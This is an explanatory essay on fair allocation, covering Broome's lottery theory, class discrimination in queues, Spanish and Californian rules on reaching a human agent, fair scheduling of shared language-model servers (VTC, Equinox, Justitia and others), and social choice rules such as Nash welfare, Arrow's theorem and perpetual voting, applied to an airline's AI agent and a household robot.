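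The number of people doesn't strengthen anyone's claim either. Suppose a hotel clerk has one hour before the desk closes and can settle either one complicated case or five simple ones. If all six callers have equally strong claims, Broome thinks the fairest thing is to toss a coin between the one and the five. But Broome also thinks fairness is only one consideration, and a large enough gain can outweigh it. A designer who accepts the theory could still help the five, while admitting that this is somewhat unfair to the one.

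Critics have attacked both the lotteries and the weights. *Broome's Theory of Fairness and the Problem of Quantifying the Strengths of Claims* (Kirkpatrick and Eastwood, 2014) objects that the weights are almost impossible to calculate. *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims* (Sharadin) replies that this objection fails. An AI agent faces the difficulty under the c-mu rule too, since that rule also needs numbers, but the c-mu rule tolerates rough numbers better. In the example, it puts B first whether each minute of A's wait has a weight of 1 or 9, while the weighted lottery would give A a 50% chance of going first at a weight of 1 and a 90% chance at 9.

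It is also doubtful whether a chance satisfies a claim, since the person who loses the draw still has no hotel room. Vong (2015), in *Fairness, Benefiting by Lottery and the Chancy Satisfaction of Moral Claims*, criticises Broome's answer, sets out four requirements for an adequate account, and proposes an alternative. Wu (2022) also finds several problems in Broome's theory but defends its central idea that fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength.

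Another practical problem with weighted lotteries is that someone with a trivial request will occasionally be served before someone in serious trouble. We could avoid this by always satisfying stronger claims first and drawing lots only for ties, but then a tiny difference in strength, which the agent may have estimated wrongly, decides who is served first. A reasonable compromise is to sort callers into a few broad bands of urgency and treat everyone within a band as equal. The agent could then serve each band in order of arrival. On the night of the storm, that order is partly random, though it favours people who were free to call immediately.

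Proportionality alone doesn't give the agent a reason to serve anyone. If it left every caller on hold all night, it would still treat their claims equally, because none would be satisfied. Minimising losses does give it a reason, because every minute of avoidable waiting counts as a loss. An allocation policy therefore needs to include both aims.

### Discrimination between classes of customers

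Most businesses sort customers into classes. Raz and colleagues measure how this affects each class using RAQFM, a measure that scores discrimination by comparing the service each person gets with an equal share. They average the scores of a class's members and call the result average class discrimination.

In one example from Raz and colleagues, a call centre is busy 80% of the time. Half its customers need only a brief approval, and the other half need several minutes of full attention. The researchers compared first come, first served with a rule that interrupts long calls for short ones. Priority for short calls was fairer overall when long calls took more than about twice as long as short ones on average, though the exact threshold depended on how much call lengths varied within each type. Below that threshold, first come, first served was fairer, and putting the longer calls first reduced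 fairness.

They also prove that if a higher class can always interrupt a lower one, the top class never does worse than its equal share on average and the bottom class never does better. Among the classes in between, a higher class doesn't always do better than a lower one. In a simulation with four classes, shortening the second class's requests was enough to put the results out of rank order.

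Averages for whole classes can hide unfairness to individuals. If two classes take turns going first, neither class is worse off on average, but each time someone in the class that goes second is worse off.

The opposite problem matters more for vulnerable customers. Raz and colleagues show that a low overall unfairness score guarantees low discrimination for large classes, but a small class can still do very badly. If 5% of callers are 4 minutes short of their equal share and everyone else is about 13 seconds over, the variance is about 0.84. If instead half the callers were one minute short and half one minute over, the variance would be 1, a worse score. An airline could therefore improve its overall score while consistently failing callers with disabilities, and would notice only if it measured their service separately.

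Some businesses give each class of customer its own staff instead. Raz and colleagues studied 12 servers and two equally common types of customer, one needing twice as much time as the other. Dividing the servers equally was very unfair to the customers with longer requests. The best division gave those customers eight servers and the others four, with an unfairness score of 121. When all customers waited in a single line for all 12 servers, the score was only 13.8. A separate desk for one class of passengers can leave staff idle while other passengers queue.

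A storm is more like the "rush hour" they also examine, in which all the customers arrive at once. With many customers, an eight-to-four division now put those with short requests at a disadvantage, while six-to-six favoured them. Seven-to-five came close to treating both types alike. So staffing that is fair on a normal day may be unfair during a storm.

Class discrimination measures who gains and who loses under a priority rule, but not whether the reason for the rule is good. It counts six extra minutes for a frequent flyer the same as six for a stranded family. The calculations provide a justification for putting short requests first, but priority for any other reason needs one from outside the measure.

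### What the law requires

Spain has recently put several of these grounds into law. *Ley 10/2025, de 26 de diciembre* (BOE, Spain's official gazette, 2025) sets minimum standards for customer service. It covers large companies and providers of basic services, including airlines, although rules for particular sectors take precedence. Companies had twelve months to adapt, until 28 December 2026 according to Margarita Salvador's *Cuenta atrás para adaptarse a la Ley de Servicios de Atención* (2026).

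The law allows companies to use chatbots, but not as the only form of customer service. A customer who contacts a company by phone or online can ask for a human at any point. The company must ensure that 95% of these requests are answered "on average" in under three minutes, and the same limit applies to incoming calls. Because the target combines a percentage with an average, it is unclear exactly how to calculate it. It also does little to limit the wait for the slowest 5%, who could be the same kind of customer every time, although the law forbids companies to cut people off because they have waited too long.

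The law explicitly takes vulnerability into account by requiring that people aged 65 or over and people with disabilities get priority over other customers on the phone. For the rules on accessible service, it presumes that customers are vulnerable if they say so. They don't have to prove it, but the rule relies on their honesty.

More urgent questions have shorter deadlines. Companies that supply basic services continuously must respond within two hours to questions about an interruption, such as a power cut. Complaints about billing must be answered within five days, and most other matters within fifteen working days. When a breakdown affects many customers of a water, energy or telecoms company, the company must update all of them at the same time. An airline could do the same, because one message to everyone on a cancelled flight may remove hundreds of calls from the queue.

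The Spanish law seems to rule out charging callers to move up the line, because customer service must be free and may not bring the company extra income, directly or indirectly, at customers' expense. It is less clear whether an expensive ticket or a loyalty scheme may include faster support. The law also requires service to be non-discriminatory, but it doesn't specify whether a faster line for frequent flyers would break that rule.

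California has set a longer time limit with a fallback. Its Right to Human Customer Service Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026), businesses must try to connect a customer with a person within 15 minutes or call back. Faisal (2026), in *California Gives Customers the Right to a Human Agent*, adds that the company must book the callback within one business day. The act applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that offer customer service chatbots, and it forbids them to present a chatbot as a human. A callback spares the customer a long wait on hold, but it is also a promise that the agent has to keep track of when new callers arrive.

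Under both laws, the AI agent can still solve problems and suggest who needs a human most urgently, but it can't refuse to pass someone on just because it considers the case easy. More people may therefore wait for a human, so the order in which they are served matters more.

Other American rules may follow. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 state chatbot bills introduced in 2026. The *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* (2025), which went to a US Senate committee in July 2025, would require businesses to disclose their use of AI at the start of a call and to transfer customers "immediately" to a human in the United States if they ask. With forty flights cancelled and only a few staff available, the airline couldn't transfer everyone immediately, and the bill's transfer requirement contains no rule about who should go first.

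## How is a shared AI system's computing capacity divided among its users?

A business can start as many copies of an AI agent as it likes, but every copy needs chips that many other customers may also be using. The company that runs the underlying language model therefore has to manage a queue of clients, meaning the accounts that send requests. A client may be one developer or an airline with thousands of callers.

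### Why language models are hard to share

A language model first processes the whole prompt in parallel, then writes its answer one token at a time. Writing a single answer leaves most of a chip idle, so servers work on a batch of requests from many clients at once. After each step, the server removes finished answers from the batch and admits waiting requests if there is room. The limit is mostly memory, because the chip has to keep a cache of results for every token of every request in the batch.

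Nobody knows in advance how long a language model's answer will be, so the amount of computation a request needs becomes clear only as the model writes. This differs from network routing, where a data packet's size is known before it is sent. Serving the shortest job first would therefore require predicting each answer's length.

Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models*, note that most servers take requests in order of arrival. A client that sends many requests at once therefore delays everyone behind it. Long answers can also delay other clients, as Bali, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2026) showed in *Token Latency Fairness*. In their test, four clients each sent one request every two seconds. Three wanted answers of 50 tokens and the fourth wanted 6,000. On a standard server with no fairness rule, the slowest 1% of requests for short answers waited at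 least 217 seconds for their first token. When each client had a fixed quarter of the memory, the figure was 0.9 seconds.

### Rate limits

The usual remedy is a rate limit, which caps how much a client can ask for in a given period. OpenAI's *Rate limits* lists fair access and preventing abuse among the reasons for these caps. The company limits both requests and tokens, per minute and per day. Limiting only requests would not have helped the light clients in Bali and colleagues' experiment, because all four clients sent requests equally often.

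A fixed limit also wastes capacity when few clients are active, because the server rejects requests even when its chips are idle. Sheng and colleagues measured this by replaying ten minutes of traffic from 27 clients, based on records from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing AI models. A limit of five requests a minute kept response times similar for everyone, but the server produced only about 340 tokens a second, against 779 with no limit. Raising the limit to 30 increased output to 747 tokens a second but also lengthened waits. The five-request limit gave the smallest average gap in service between clients, which shows that a server can achieve a small gap by refusing a lot of work.

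The division also depends on who counts as a client. OpenAI applies its limits to organisations and projects rather than individual users, so one employee's overnight job can use up the limit that a whole team depends on.

### Max-min fair sharing

Max-min fair sharing protects light users without leaving capacity idle. The server offers everyone an equal share. Anyone who needs less gets all they need, and the server divides what is left equally among the rest, repeating this until it runs out of capacity or requests. Nobody can then get more unless someone with the same amount or less gives something up.

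In one of Sheng and colleagues' experiments, three clients sent 15, 30 and 90 requests a minute to a server that could handle roughly 98. An equal share would be about 33. The first two clients needed less than that, so the server could handle all their requests and still process about 53 a minute for the third. Capping each client at 33 would have left a fifth of the server's capacity unused while the third client waited.

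### The Virtual Token Counter

Sheng and colleagues designed the Virtual Token Counter (VTC) to approximate max-min sharing when answer lengths are unknown. It works as follows:

1. Each client has a counter of the service it has received, starting at zero.
2. When there is room in the batch, the server looks at the clients with requests waiting, picks the one with the smallest counter, and admits its oldest request. It repeats this until the next request doesn't fit.
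3. The server adds the request's input tokens to the client's counter on admission, and each output token as the model writes it. In the experiments an input token counts as 1 and an output token as 2, because output is more expensive to produce.
4. When a client with nothing waiting sends a new request, the server lifts its counter to the smallest counter among the clients already waiting, unless it is higher already. If nobody is waiting, the server uses the counter of the client that last left the queue.

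To see the effect, take a server that handles one request at a time. Client A has ten requests queued, and client B then sends two. All twelve cost one unit, both counters start at zero, and ties go to whoever asked first. Under first come, first served, B's requests come 11th and 12th. Under the counter, they come 2nd and 4th:

| Turn | A's counter before | B's counter before | Client served |
|---|---|---|---|
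| 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | B |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | A |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | B |
| 5 to 12 | 2, then rising | 2 | A |

If each request takes a minute, B's requests are all finished after 4 minutes instead of 12, and A's after 12 instead of 10. The mean finishing time over all twelve requests is 6.5 minutes either way. The counter here shifts waiting to the client that asked for more, without reducing the total.

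The lift stops clients from saving up unused service. Suppose A has used the server alone all morning and A's counter stands at 50. If B arrived with a counter of zero and plenty of requests, it would get the next 50 turns in a row. With the lift, B starts at 50 and the two alternate. When Sheng and colleagues removed the lift, a client that had been active only every other minute went on to get far more than its share. The lift seems right for strangers who share a server, but a household might well feel that someone who asked for nothing all week has earned some extra help.

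Sheng and colleagues prove that, over any period in which two clients both have requests waiting throughout, the service they receive differs by at most

2 × max(w_in × L, w_out × M).

Here w_in and w_out are the weights of input and output tokens, L is the maximum input length, and M is the number of tokens that fit in a batch. The proof uses the fact that the counters of waiting clients never differ by more than the maximum in this formula. While a client is waiting, its counter rises only by the service it receives, so the difference in service between two clients over the period is at most the gap between their counters at the start plus the gap at the end.

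With the weights above, inputs of up to about 1,000 tokens and a batch of 10,000 tokens, the bound is 40,000 weighted tokens, or about 62 average requests from the Chatbot Arena traffic. This is large, but it doesn't grow with the time clients stay busy. The bound depends on batch size because the server may fill the batch with one client's requests before the answers' lengths are known, and VTC never interrupts an answer. No scheduler that avoids both interruptions and idle room can guarantee a bound less than half as large.

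On the Chatbot Arena traffic, VTC cut the average service gap to 252, from 434 under first come, first served, with practically the same output. Waiting times rose sharply only for clients that asked for more than their share.

### Equal tokens, unequal delays

A client can receive its fair share of tokens and still get them late. Sheng and colleagues prove a limit on how long a client with no other requests must wait before the server admits its next one, but the limit grows with the number of clients. With 27 clients and a server that delivers 1,000 weighted tokens a second, the limit is about 17 minutes.

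*Equinox* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) objects that token counts are a poor measure of both what users experience and what the chips do. Many short requests and a few long ones can use the same number of tokens but differ greatly in delay and in how busy they keep the chips. Reading a prompt depends mainly on computing power, while writing the response depends mainly on memory and takes over 90% of the total time.

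Their system, also called Equinox, keeps two counters for each client. For a client with priority weight ω, each request adds the following to the user counter:

ω × (input tokens + 4 × output tokens) / (1 + 0.1 × (time waited + predicted running time))

The server keeps a user counter and a resource counter for each client. The user counter rises by less for a client that has waited longer, so that client is served again sooner. The resource counter rises by ω times the predicted speed in tokens per second times the predicted share of the chip in use. The server puts the two counters on a common scale, adds them with weights of 0.7 for the user counter and 0.3 for the resource counter, and serves the client with the lowest total.

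The user formula reduces what a request adds to the counter for time spent running as well as time spent waiting, so long answers oddly add less per token. Suppose the model writes 50 tokens a second, and ignore the input and any waiting. If time is in seconds, an answer of 500 tokens adds 2,000 / 2 = 1,000 to the counter, while one of 5,000 tokens adds 20,000 / 11, or about 1,800. The second answer is ten times as long but adds less than twice as much.

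Wei and colleagues report that Equinox produced up to 1.3 times the output of VTC, cut the wait for the first token by up to 60%, and was 13% fairer. The fairness figure is weak evidence, because they calculated it from the same combined score that Equinox tries to equalise. A better test is the gap in weighted tokens between two clients with very different requests, which averaged 1,106 under VTC and 151 under Equinox. But Equinox's result depended on a predictor made of three specialised models. With a simpler predictor, its gap was 1,005, so accurate predictions seem to matter at least as much as the second counter. The two weights also trade off directly, since raising the user weight from 0.5 to 0.9 made delays more equal but reduced output by 20%.

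In a test by Bali and colleagues with 50-token and 6,000-token answers, VTC still left the slowest 1% of the light clients' requests waiting at least 92.5 seconds. VTC puts light clients at the front of the queue, but this helps little while another client's long answers fill the memory. Their system, FairInference, is designed to limit delay by giving each token a deadline. If a token would have arrived after *d* seconds had the client owned an equal slice of the machine, it must arrive within *d* + δ seconds on the shared one, where the operator chooses δ. The server estimates when each token would have arrived on the private slice and schedules work to meet the resulting deadlines. It also protects part of each light client's cache and interrupts heavy clients if necessary.

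With δ set to 5 seconds, the light clients' time fell from 92.5 seconds to 1.14, and the heavy client received slightly more tokens per second than under VTC. The guarantee applies only to clients that stay within their share, and only while new prompts arrive below a certain rate. To keep it, a provider still needs a rate limit, but one based on what the machine can handle.

### Long agent tasks

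An AI agent may call the model dozens of times to finish one task, and a scheduler that handles each call separately cannot account for the total delay across them. In *SAGA*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) ran tests on coding tasks that took 37 steps on average, so a delay of 5 seconds at each step would add about three minutes to the average task.

Lee, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving*, measure how far a whole task has fallen behind. They divide the total service the task was entitled to under equal sharing by the work it has completed. Suppose four agents share one machine, and a task that needs 10 minutes of machine time takes 60 minutes to finish. It was entitled to a quarter of the 60 minutes, or 15, and dividing that by 10 gives a score of 1.5. RAQFM, the queueing measure that compares each person's service with an equal share, instead subtracts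 the 15 minutes from the 10, which gives −5 minutes. Dividing makes the same shortfall count for more when the task is short.

The Duru scheduler gives priority to the task furthest behind. Compared with a strong existing system, it cut the scores of the worst-treated 1% of tasks by 44% on average, while output ranged from 92% to 127% of that system's. Fairness got worse in one of 15 set-ups, where long prompts slowed answers the model was already writing.

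Lee and colleagues also show that an efficient policy can hurt a few users badly. When an agent pauses to run a program or search the web, the server can keep its cache so that the model doesn't have to reread everything when the agent resumes. In one test, this improved the median score from 1.4 to 1.0 but worsened the 99th-percentile score from 6.6 to 10.7, because paused agents were holding memory that others needed.

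A system can also be fair to whole tasks without splitting the machine equally. *Justitia* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) works out the order agents would finish in under equal sharing, then serves them in that order, giving each as much of the machine as it can use. When everyone asks together, this is the same as shortest job first, which let Ben and Chloe finish sooner than under equal sharing without delaying Ana. It differs from shortest job first when short requests keep arriving, because each agent keeps the place it got on arrival, so newcomers can't push a long task back forever.

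In a test with 300 agents, Justitia's average completion time was 57.5% lower than VTC's, and 92% of agents finished no later than they would have under VTC. Justitia has to predict how much computing each task will need, but when those predictions were randomly off by up to a factor of three, the average completion time rose by only 9.5%. For tasks that are useless until finished, Justitia looks like a better policy than sharing capacity equally at every moment.

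### What the counters leave out

All these systems measure how much service clients receive, or how late it comes, but not how much it matters. 500 tokens of output count the same for a client who wants a birthday poem as for one who wants help for a stranded family. They also count the same whether the answer is right, wrong or padded, so a client whose agent fails and has to retry uses up more of its share.

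SAGA comes closest to including urgency. It divides the work each task still needs by the time left until its deadline, then sums the results for each client to set that client's priority. In a test with ten clients, 98.7% of the light users' tasks met their deadlines, against 43.2% on a standard server, though peak output was about 30% lower than with a scheduler built for volume. But Guo and colleagues set each deadline at one and a half times the task's expected duration, so the deadlines reflected the tasks' length rather than their importance. If clients could choose their own deadlines, they could gain priority by claiming to be in a hurry, or by submitting more tasks.

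Providers can also give some clients more weight. In a weighted version of VTC, a client with twice another's weight gets twice the service when both have requests waiting. Lee and colleagues list cloud companies that sell faster "priority" processing and cheaper, slower tiers. These tiers set priority by what a client pays, which is only a rough guide to need.

When a storm strands an airline's passengers overnight, the model provider might treat the airline as a single client and count all its usage together. The airline's own agent can tell which requests are for a family with nowhere to sleep and which are for a copy of a receipt, but the provider can't. The agent therefore has to send the family's request first, perhaps paying for priority processing, and leave the receipt for a cheaper tier.

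## What should the agent do when people want incompatible outcomes?

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe want to watch a film together and ask their household robot to choose one. They can only watch one film, so a second robot wouldn't help. They have equal standing, so the robot can't defer to one of them. It has a shortlist of three films and a score for how much each person would gain from each film, where 0 means no better than an evening without a film.

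| | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Sum | Lowest | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, a horror film | 10 | 9 | 0 | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| Y, a nature documentary | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 5 | 125 |
| Z, a thriller | 8 | 7 | 3 | 18 | 3 | 168 |

### Sum, maximin and Nash welfare

A social welfare function is a formula that turns each person's gain from an outcome into one score for the group. If the agent adds up the gains, the horror film scores highest. Under maximin, the best option is the one whose worst-off person does best, which is the documentary. Under Nash welfare, which multiplies everyone's gains together, the thriller scores highest. The mathematician John Nash proposed this method in 1950 as a solution to bargaining problems.

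The sum counts every point equally, whoever gets it. The horror film beats the thriller because Ana and Ben gain two points each, while Chloe loses only three. Maximin ranks films by their lowest score alone. It therefore ranks a film worth 3.1 to everybody above the thriller, even though Ana and Ben would lose 8.8 points between them and Chloe would gain only 0.1.

Nash welfare compares proportional changes. Switching from the documentary to the thriller multiplies Ana's gain by 1.6, Ben's by 1.4 and Chloe's by 0.6. The product of these is about 1.34, which is more than 1, so the switch is an improvement. A single zero makes the product zero, so the horror film would lose even if it were worth 1,000 each to Ana and Ben. When every option leaves somebody with nothing, *Fair Public Decision Making* (Conitzer, Freeman and Shah, 2016) first maximizes the number of people who gain something,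 then maximizes the product of only those people's gains.

Errors in the numbers also affect the rules differently. Suppose Chloe rarely gives high scores and the robot doubles hers to compensate. The thriller now has the highest sum, at 21, and the highest minimum, at 6, so ranking by sum and maximin both switch to it. Nash welfare still picks the thriller, because doubling one person's gains doubles every product. But Nash welfare does depend on what counts as zero. If Chloe will get a dessert worth 10 to her whichever film they watch, and the robot adds it to her original gains, the products become 900, 375 and 728 and the horror film wins. Maximin also switches to the horror film, while the ranking by sum stays the same.

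### Harsanyi's theorem

The best-known argument for adding up gains comes from the economist John Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). The paper defines utility through choices between gambles, as John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had done. On this definition, Ana's 8 for the thriller means that she is indifferent between watching it for certain and taking a gamble with an 80% chance of the horror film and a 20% chance of no film.

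The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out the theorem's three premises:

1. Each person's ranking of gambles follows expected utility theory, so a gamble is worth the average of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities.
2. The group's ranking of gambles follows expected utility theory too.
3. If everyone finds one gamble at least as good as another, the group ranks it at least as high. If somebody also finds it better, the group ranks it higher.

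The group's ranking must therefore be a sum of the individual utilities, each measured on a suitable scale. Choosing a scale for each person's utility amounts to choosing that person's weight.

A small case shows why the other rules fail. Ana's favourite film is worth 10 to her and nothing to Ben, and Ben's favourite is worth 10 to him and nothing to Ana. If the robot tosses a coin to choose between them, each person expects a gain of 5. The third premise implies that the toss must be exactly as good for the group as a film worth 5 to both. The second implies that it must be worth the average of its two possible results. Nash welfare gives both results a score of 0, but gives the film worth 5 to both a score of 25. Under maximin, the scores are 0 and 5. Only the sum gives the same score, 10, by both methods.

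The robot could try to keep using Nash welfare by applying it to the expected gains, so that the toss also scores 25. But it would then prefer the toss to either film the toss could select, which violates expected utility theory. The economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that this preference is not a mistake, because a fair chance can be valuable in itself. On that view, the second premise is wrong for groups. Broome's argument for holding a lottery when two people have equal claims to one hotel voucher also supports this view.

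Another objection is that the premises don't determine how to weigh one person's gains against another's. With equal weights the horror film wins, but if Chloe's gains count double the thriller wins by 21 to 20, and if they count triple the documentary wins by 25 to 24. A robot that knew only Harsanyi's theorem could justify any of the three films. It might rescale the numbers so that everyone's favourite is worth 1 and watching nothing is worth 0, which would favour the thriller. But that treats someone who hardly cares about films as if they cared as much as everyone else.

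Amartya Sen and John Weymark also questioned whether utilities derived from gambles measure well-being at all. A person's choices between gambles may reflect how cautious they are as well as how much they would enjoy each result. Greaves replies that the dispute is largely about words, because terms like "well-being" had no precise numerical meaning before decision theory, so Harsanyi could not have got that meaning wrong. A robot would still have trouble measuring these utilities in practice, since few people will answer questions about imaginary gambles before watching a film.

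The sum also doesn't depend on how gains are distributed, so gains of 19, 0 and 0 count as much as the horror film's 10, 9 and 0. Someone who cares about equality can reject the third premise. For example, one coin toss might give Ana and Ben 10 each on heads and nothing on tails, while another gives 10 only to Ana on heads and 10 only to Ben on tails. Each person's prospects are the same in both, so the premise implies that the tosses are equally good, even though the second always leaves one person with 10 and the other with nothing.

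In Harsanyi's second argument, an impartial observer has an equal chance of turning out to be any member of the group. The observer would expect 6.3 from the horror film, 6 from the thriller and 5 from the documentary, and so would choose the horror film. John Rawls imagined a similar choice but thought people would follow maximin and choose the documentary. Harsanyi and Rawls disagree about how much risk of being Chloe it is reasonable to take.

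### When the agent knows only rankings

People often tell an agent which option they prefer without saying by how much. If the robot learns only that Ana and Ben rank the films X, Z, Y and that Chloe ranks them Y, Z, X, it can't tell whether Chloe would hate the horror film or find it almost as good as the documentary.

Rankings can also fail to produce a group favourite. Suppose Ana ranks three films in the order comedy, western, musical, while Ben ranks them western, musical, comedy, and Chloe ranks them musical, comedy, western. Two of the three people prefer the comedy to the western, two prefer the western to the musical, and two prefer the musical to the comedy. Whichever film the robot picks, a majority would prefer a different one.

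Kenneth Arrow proved that this is a general problem. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) explains, when there are more than two options, no method of turning individual rankings into a group ranking can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- It always produces a consistent ranking, with no cycles.
- If everyone strictly prefers one option to another, the group does too.
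- There is no dictator, meaning one person whose strict preferences the group always shares.
- The group's ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.

The last condition is the least obvious. Suppose there are four films, and the robot gives each one four points for every first place, three for every second, two for every third and one for every fourth. Ana ranks them A, B, C, D, while Ben and Chloe both rank them B, A, C, D. B wins by 11 points to 10. If Ana moves B to the bottom of her list, A wins by 10 to 9, although nobody has changed their mind about whether A is better than B. Ana might be tempted to do this on purpose, and a theorem by Allan Gibbard implies that nearly every reasonable rule can tempt somebody to misreport their preferences.

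The robot can still choose a film despite Arrow's theorem, but it has to give up one of the theorem's conditions. Some are easy to give up. For example, when people disagree about a thermostat, each usually has an ideal temperature and likes other settings less the further they are from it. If Ana wants 19 degrees, Ben 21 and Chloe 24, then 21 beats every other setting in a majority vote. The robot can therefore drop the condition that its method must work for every possible set of preferences, including those of someone who likes 19 and 24 but hates 21.

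Residents could instead grade each film on a shared scale, such as "bad", "acceptable" and "good", and the robot could compare the middle grades. With an odd number of people, this meets Arrow's conditions once they are reworded for grades. The method relies on "good" meaning roughly the same to everyone. It also does little for Chloe, because treating the numbers in the first table as grades gives middle scores of 9, 5 and 7, so the horror film wins again.

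Arrow limited his framework to rankings because he held that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*). Sen showed that measuring how strongly people prefer each option doesn't avoid Arrow's impossibility result unless those measurements are comparable between people. He also argued that rankings may be enough for a voting method, but that a planner judging which outcome is best for a group may need to compare people's welfare. A household robot needs to know how miserable Chloe would be if it is supposed to choose well for all three people, but not if it only counts their votes.

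### Taking turns and perpetual voting

Film night happens every week, so the robot can make up for one week's choice the next week. Conitzer and colleagues describe a couple, Alice and Bob, who disagree about dinner and then about a film. Bob might accept Italian food if he can pick the film. In their definition, a set of decisions is proportional if each of *n* people gets at least 1/*n* of what they would get by deciding everything alone. No method can always achieve this, since a single decision between two people with opposite wishes leaves one of them with nothing. Maximising Nash welfare comes close, because each person would reach that share if one decision were changed in their favour.

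Suppose three equally important yes-or-no questions come up together, and Ana and Ben agree on every one while Chloe disagrees. Under majority rule, Chloe loses all three. Maximizing Nash welfare, which here is the product of the number of questions each person wins, gives Chloe one question, because 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 is the highest possible product. Giving her two would reduce it to 1 × 1 × 2 = 2, and giving her none would make it 0. Taking turns produces the same split, because each person decides one question and Ana and Ben also benefit from each other's choices.

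Turn-taking can miss compromises that everyone prefers. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, two people face two decisions. On each decision, each person's favourite option is worth 1 to them and nothing to the other, while a compromise is worth two thirds to both. Taking turns gives each person a total of 1, while compromising both times gives each 1⅓. Maximising Nash welfare finds the compromises, but the agent needs to know how much people value each option, and needs to know all the decisions in advance.

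Perpetual voting drops both requirements. In *Perpetual Voting*, Lackner (2020) imagines five friends who eat out every week. Three want French food and two want Indian, so majority rule would always send them to a French restaurant. A perpetual voting rule uses past decisions to give more influence to people who have been losing. Each person only has to say which options they approve of.

Lackner compares eight such rules and recommends two, one of which is Perpetual Consensus. Everyone starts with a weight of 1, and the option with the most weight behind it wins. After each decision everyone's weight rises by 1, and the winners then pay a total of *n* between them, where *n* is the number of people. Anyone whose weight isn't positive is left out of both the count and the payment. With Chloe permanently against Ana and Ben, it works like this:

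| Week | Ana's weight | Ben's weight | Chloe's weight | Who wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Ana and Ben, 2 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | Chloe, 2 to 1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | Ana and Ben, 3 to 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Ana and Ben, 2 to 1 |

Chloe gets every third film, in proportion to her share of the household. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) develops more general versions of this idea, in which a group with a given share of the voters should control the same share of the decisions.

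Simpler rules have less obvious drawbacks. Under Perpetual PAV, a person's weight is 1 divided by one more than their number of wins. After Ana and Ben win the first film, their weights are ½ each and Chloe's is 1, so the next vote is a tie. But if the robot first asks the household ten questions on which everybody agrees, all three win ten more times, and Chloe must then lose ten more films before the two sides tie again. Somebody could deliberately delay Chloe's turn by adding such questions to the agenda. Perpetual Consensus avoids this because everyone gains 1 and loses 1 after a unanimous decision.

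Perpetual Reset adds 1 to a loser's weight and sets a winner's weight back to 1. It limits losing streaks well, since nobody in a group of ten can lose 18 times in a row. Lackner proved a looser limit, about 33, for Perpetual Consensus. But Perpetual Reset isn't proportional. If ties go to Chloe, she gets every second film although she is only one person in three. *Perpetual Voting* (Lackner and Maly, 2021) shows that a rule based only on how often people have won, or only on how often they have lost, can't limit losing streaks at all, because someone with many early wins may then lose for a very long time.

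Lackner also simulated 20 voters, in groups of 14 and 6, making 20 decisions with five options each. The other recommended rule, Perpetual Quota, was among the best at both giving people their fair share of wins and spreading influence evenly. It adjusts each person's weight according to how far their wins lag behind the support for their views. Letting randomly chosen people decide did worse than most perpetual rules, probably because 20 decisions are too few for luck to even out.

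Applying this to a household raises several difficulties. If everyone wants the same film, Ana can pretend she doesn't, and her weight will rise even though the film she wants still wins. Lackner calls this the freerider effect and considers it inherent in any attempt to be fair over time. Someone who is away for a month may also return with more or less weight than they deserve, depending on the rule. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025) proposes that artificial delegates vote on behalf of absent people.

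These rules also count every decision equally, so Chloe might get her way on a film she hardly cares about and be overruled on the heating in January. Lackner suggests letting the person who cares most about a decision have their way, and giving higher priority later to those who yielded. But some decisions happen only once. If a household adopts a dog against Chloe's wishes, letting her choose the next ten films won't make up for it.

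### When people believe different things

People may also disagree about what will happen. In Critch and Russell's cake example, two people with different beliefs both prefer a bet to an even split. The same reasoning gives an exact formula for how the weights should change.

Suppose Ana thinks there is an 80% chance of rain on Friday and Ben thinks there is a 20% chance. That evening they will watch one of three films. Ana's favourite is worth 10 to her and 0 to Ben, Ben's is worth 10 to him and 0 to her, and a compromise is worth 6 to each. The weather doesn't affect how much they enjoy the films. Even so, both prefer a policy of watching Ana's film if it rains and Ben's if it stays dry, because each expects 0.8 × 10 = 8 from it, compared with 6 from the compromise.

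A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would make one person better off without making someone else worse off. Critch and Russell show that every such policy maximises a weighted sum of the principals' expected utilities, each calculated from that person's own beliefs. Let *w* with a subscript be a person's starting weight, P their probability of rain, and U(a) their gain from film *a*. The part of the sum that comes from rainy evenings is

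w_Ana × P_Ana × U_Ana(a) + w_Ben × P_Ben × U_Ben(a).

The robot can choose the film for a rainy evening separately from the film for a dry one, so it should make this part as large as possible. In effect, once it rains, the robot multiplies each person's weight by the probability they gave to rain. With equal starting weights, that gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for Ana and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for Ben. Rescaled to add up to 1, these become 0.8 and 0.2. Ana's film now scores 8, the compromise 6 and Ben's film 2.

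If Ana and Ben had given the same probability, both weights would have shrunk by the same factor and their ratio would have stayed the same. Harsanyi's fixed weights are therefore the special case in which everyone has the same beliefs.

Ben may not accept this on Friday evening. He agreed because he expected it to stay dry, and now that it has rained he gains nothing by keeping the agreement. Critch and Russell acknowledge that such a deal works only if people remain willing to uphold it once the bets are settled. They also note that principals usually keep some control over a system after its creation, which their model leaves out. A resident who can tell the robot to stop can back out much more easily than someone who has signed a contract.

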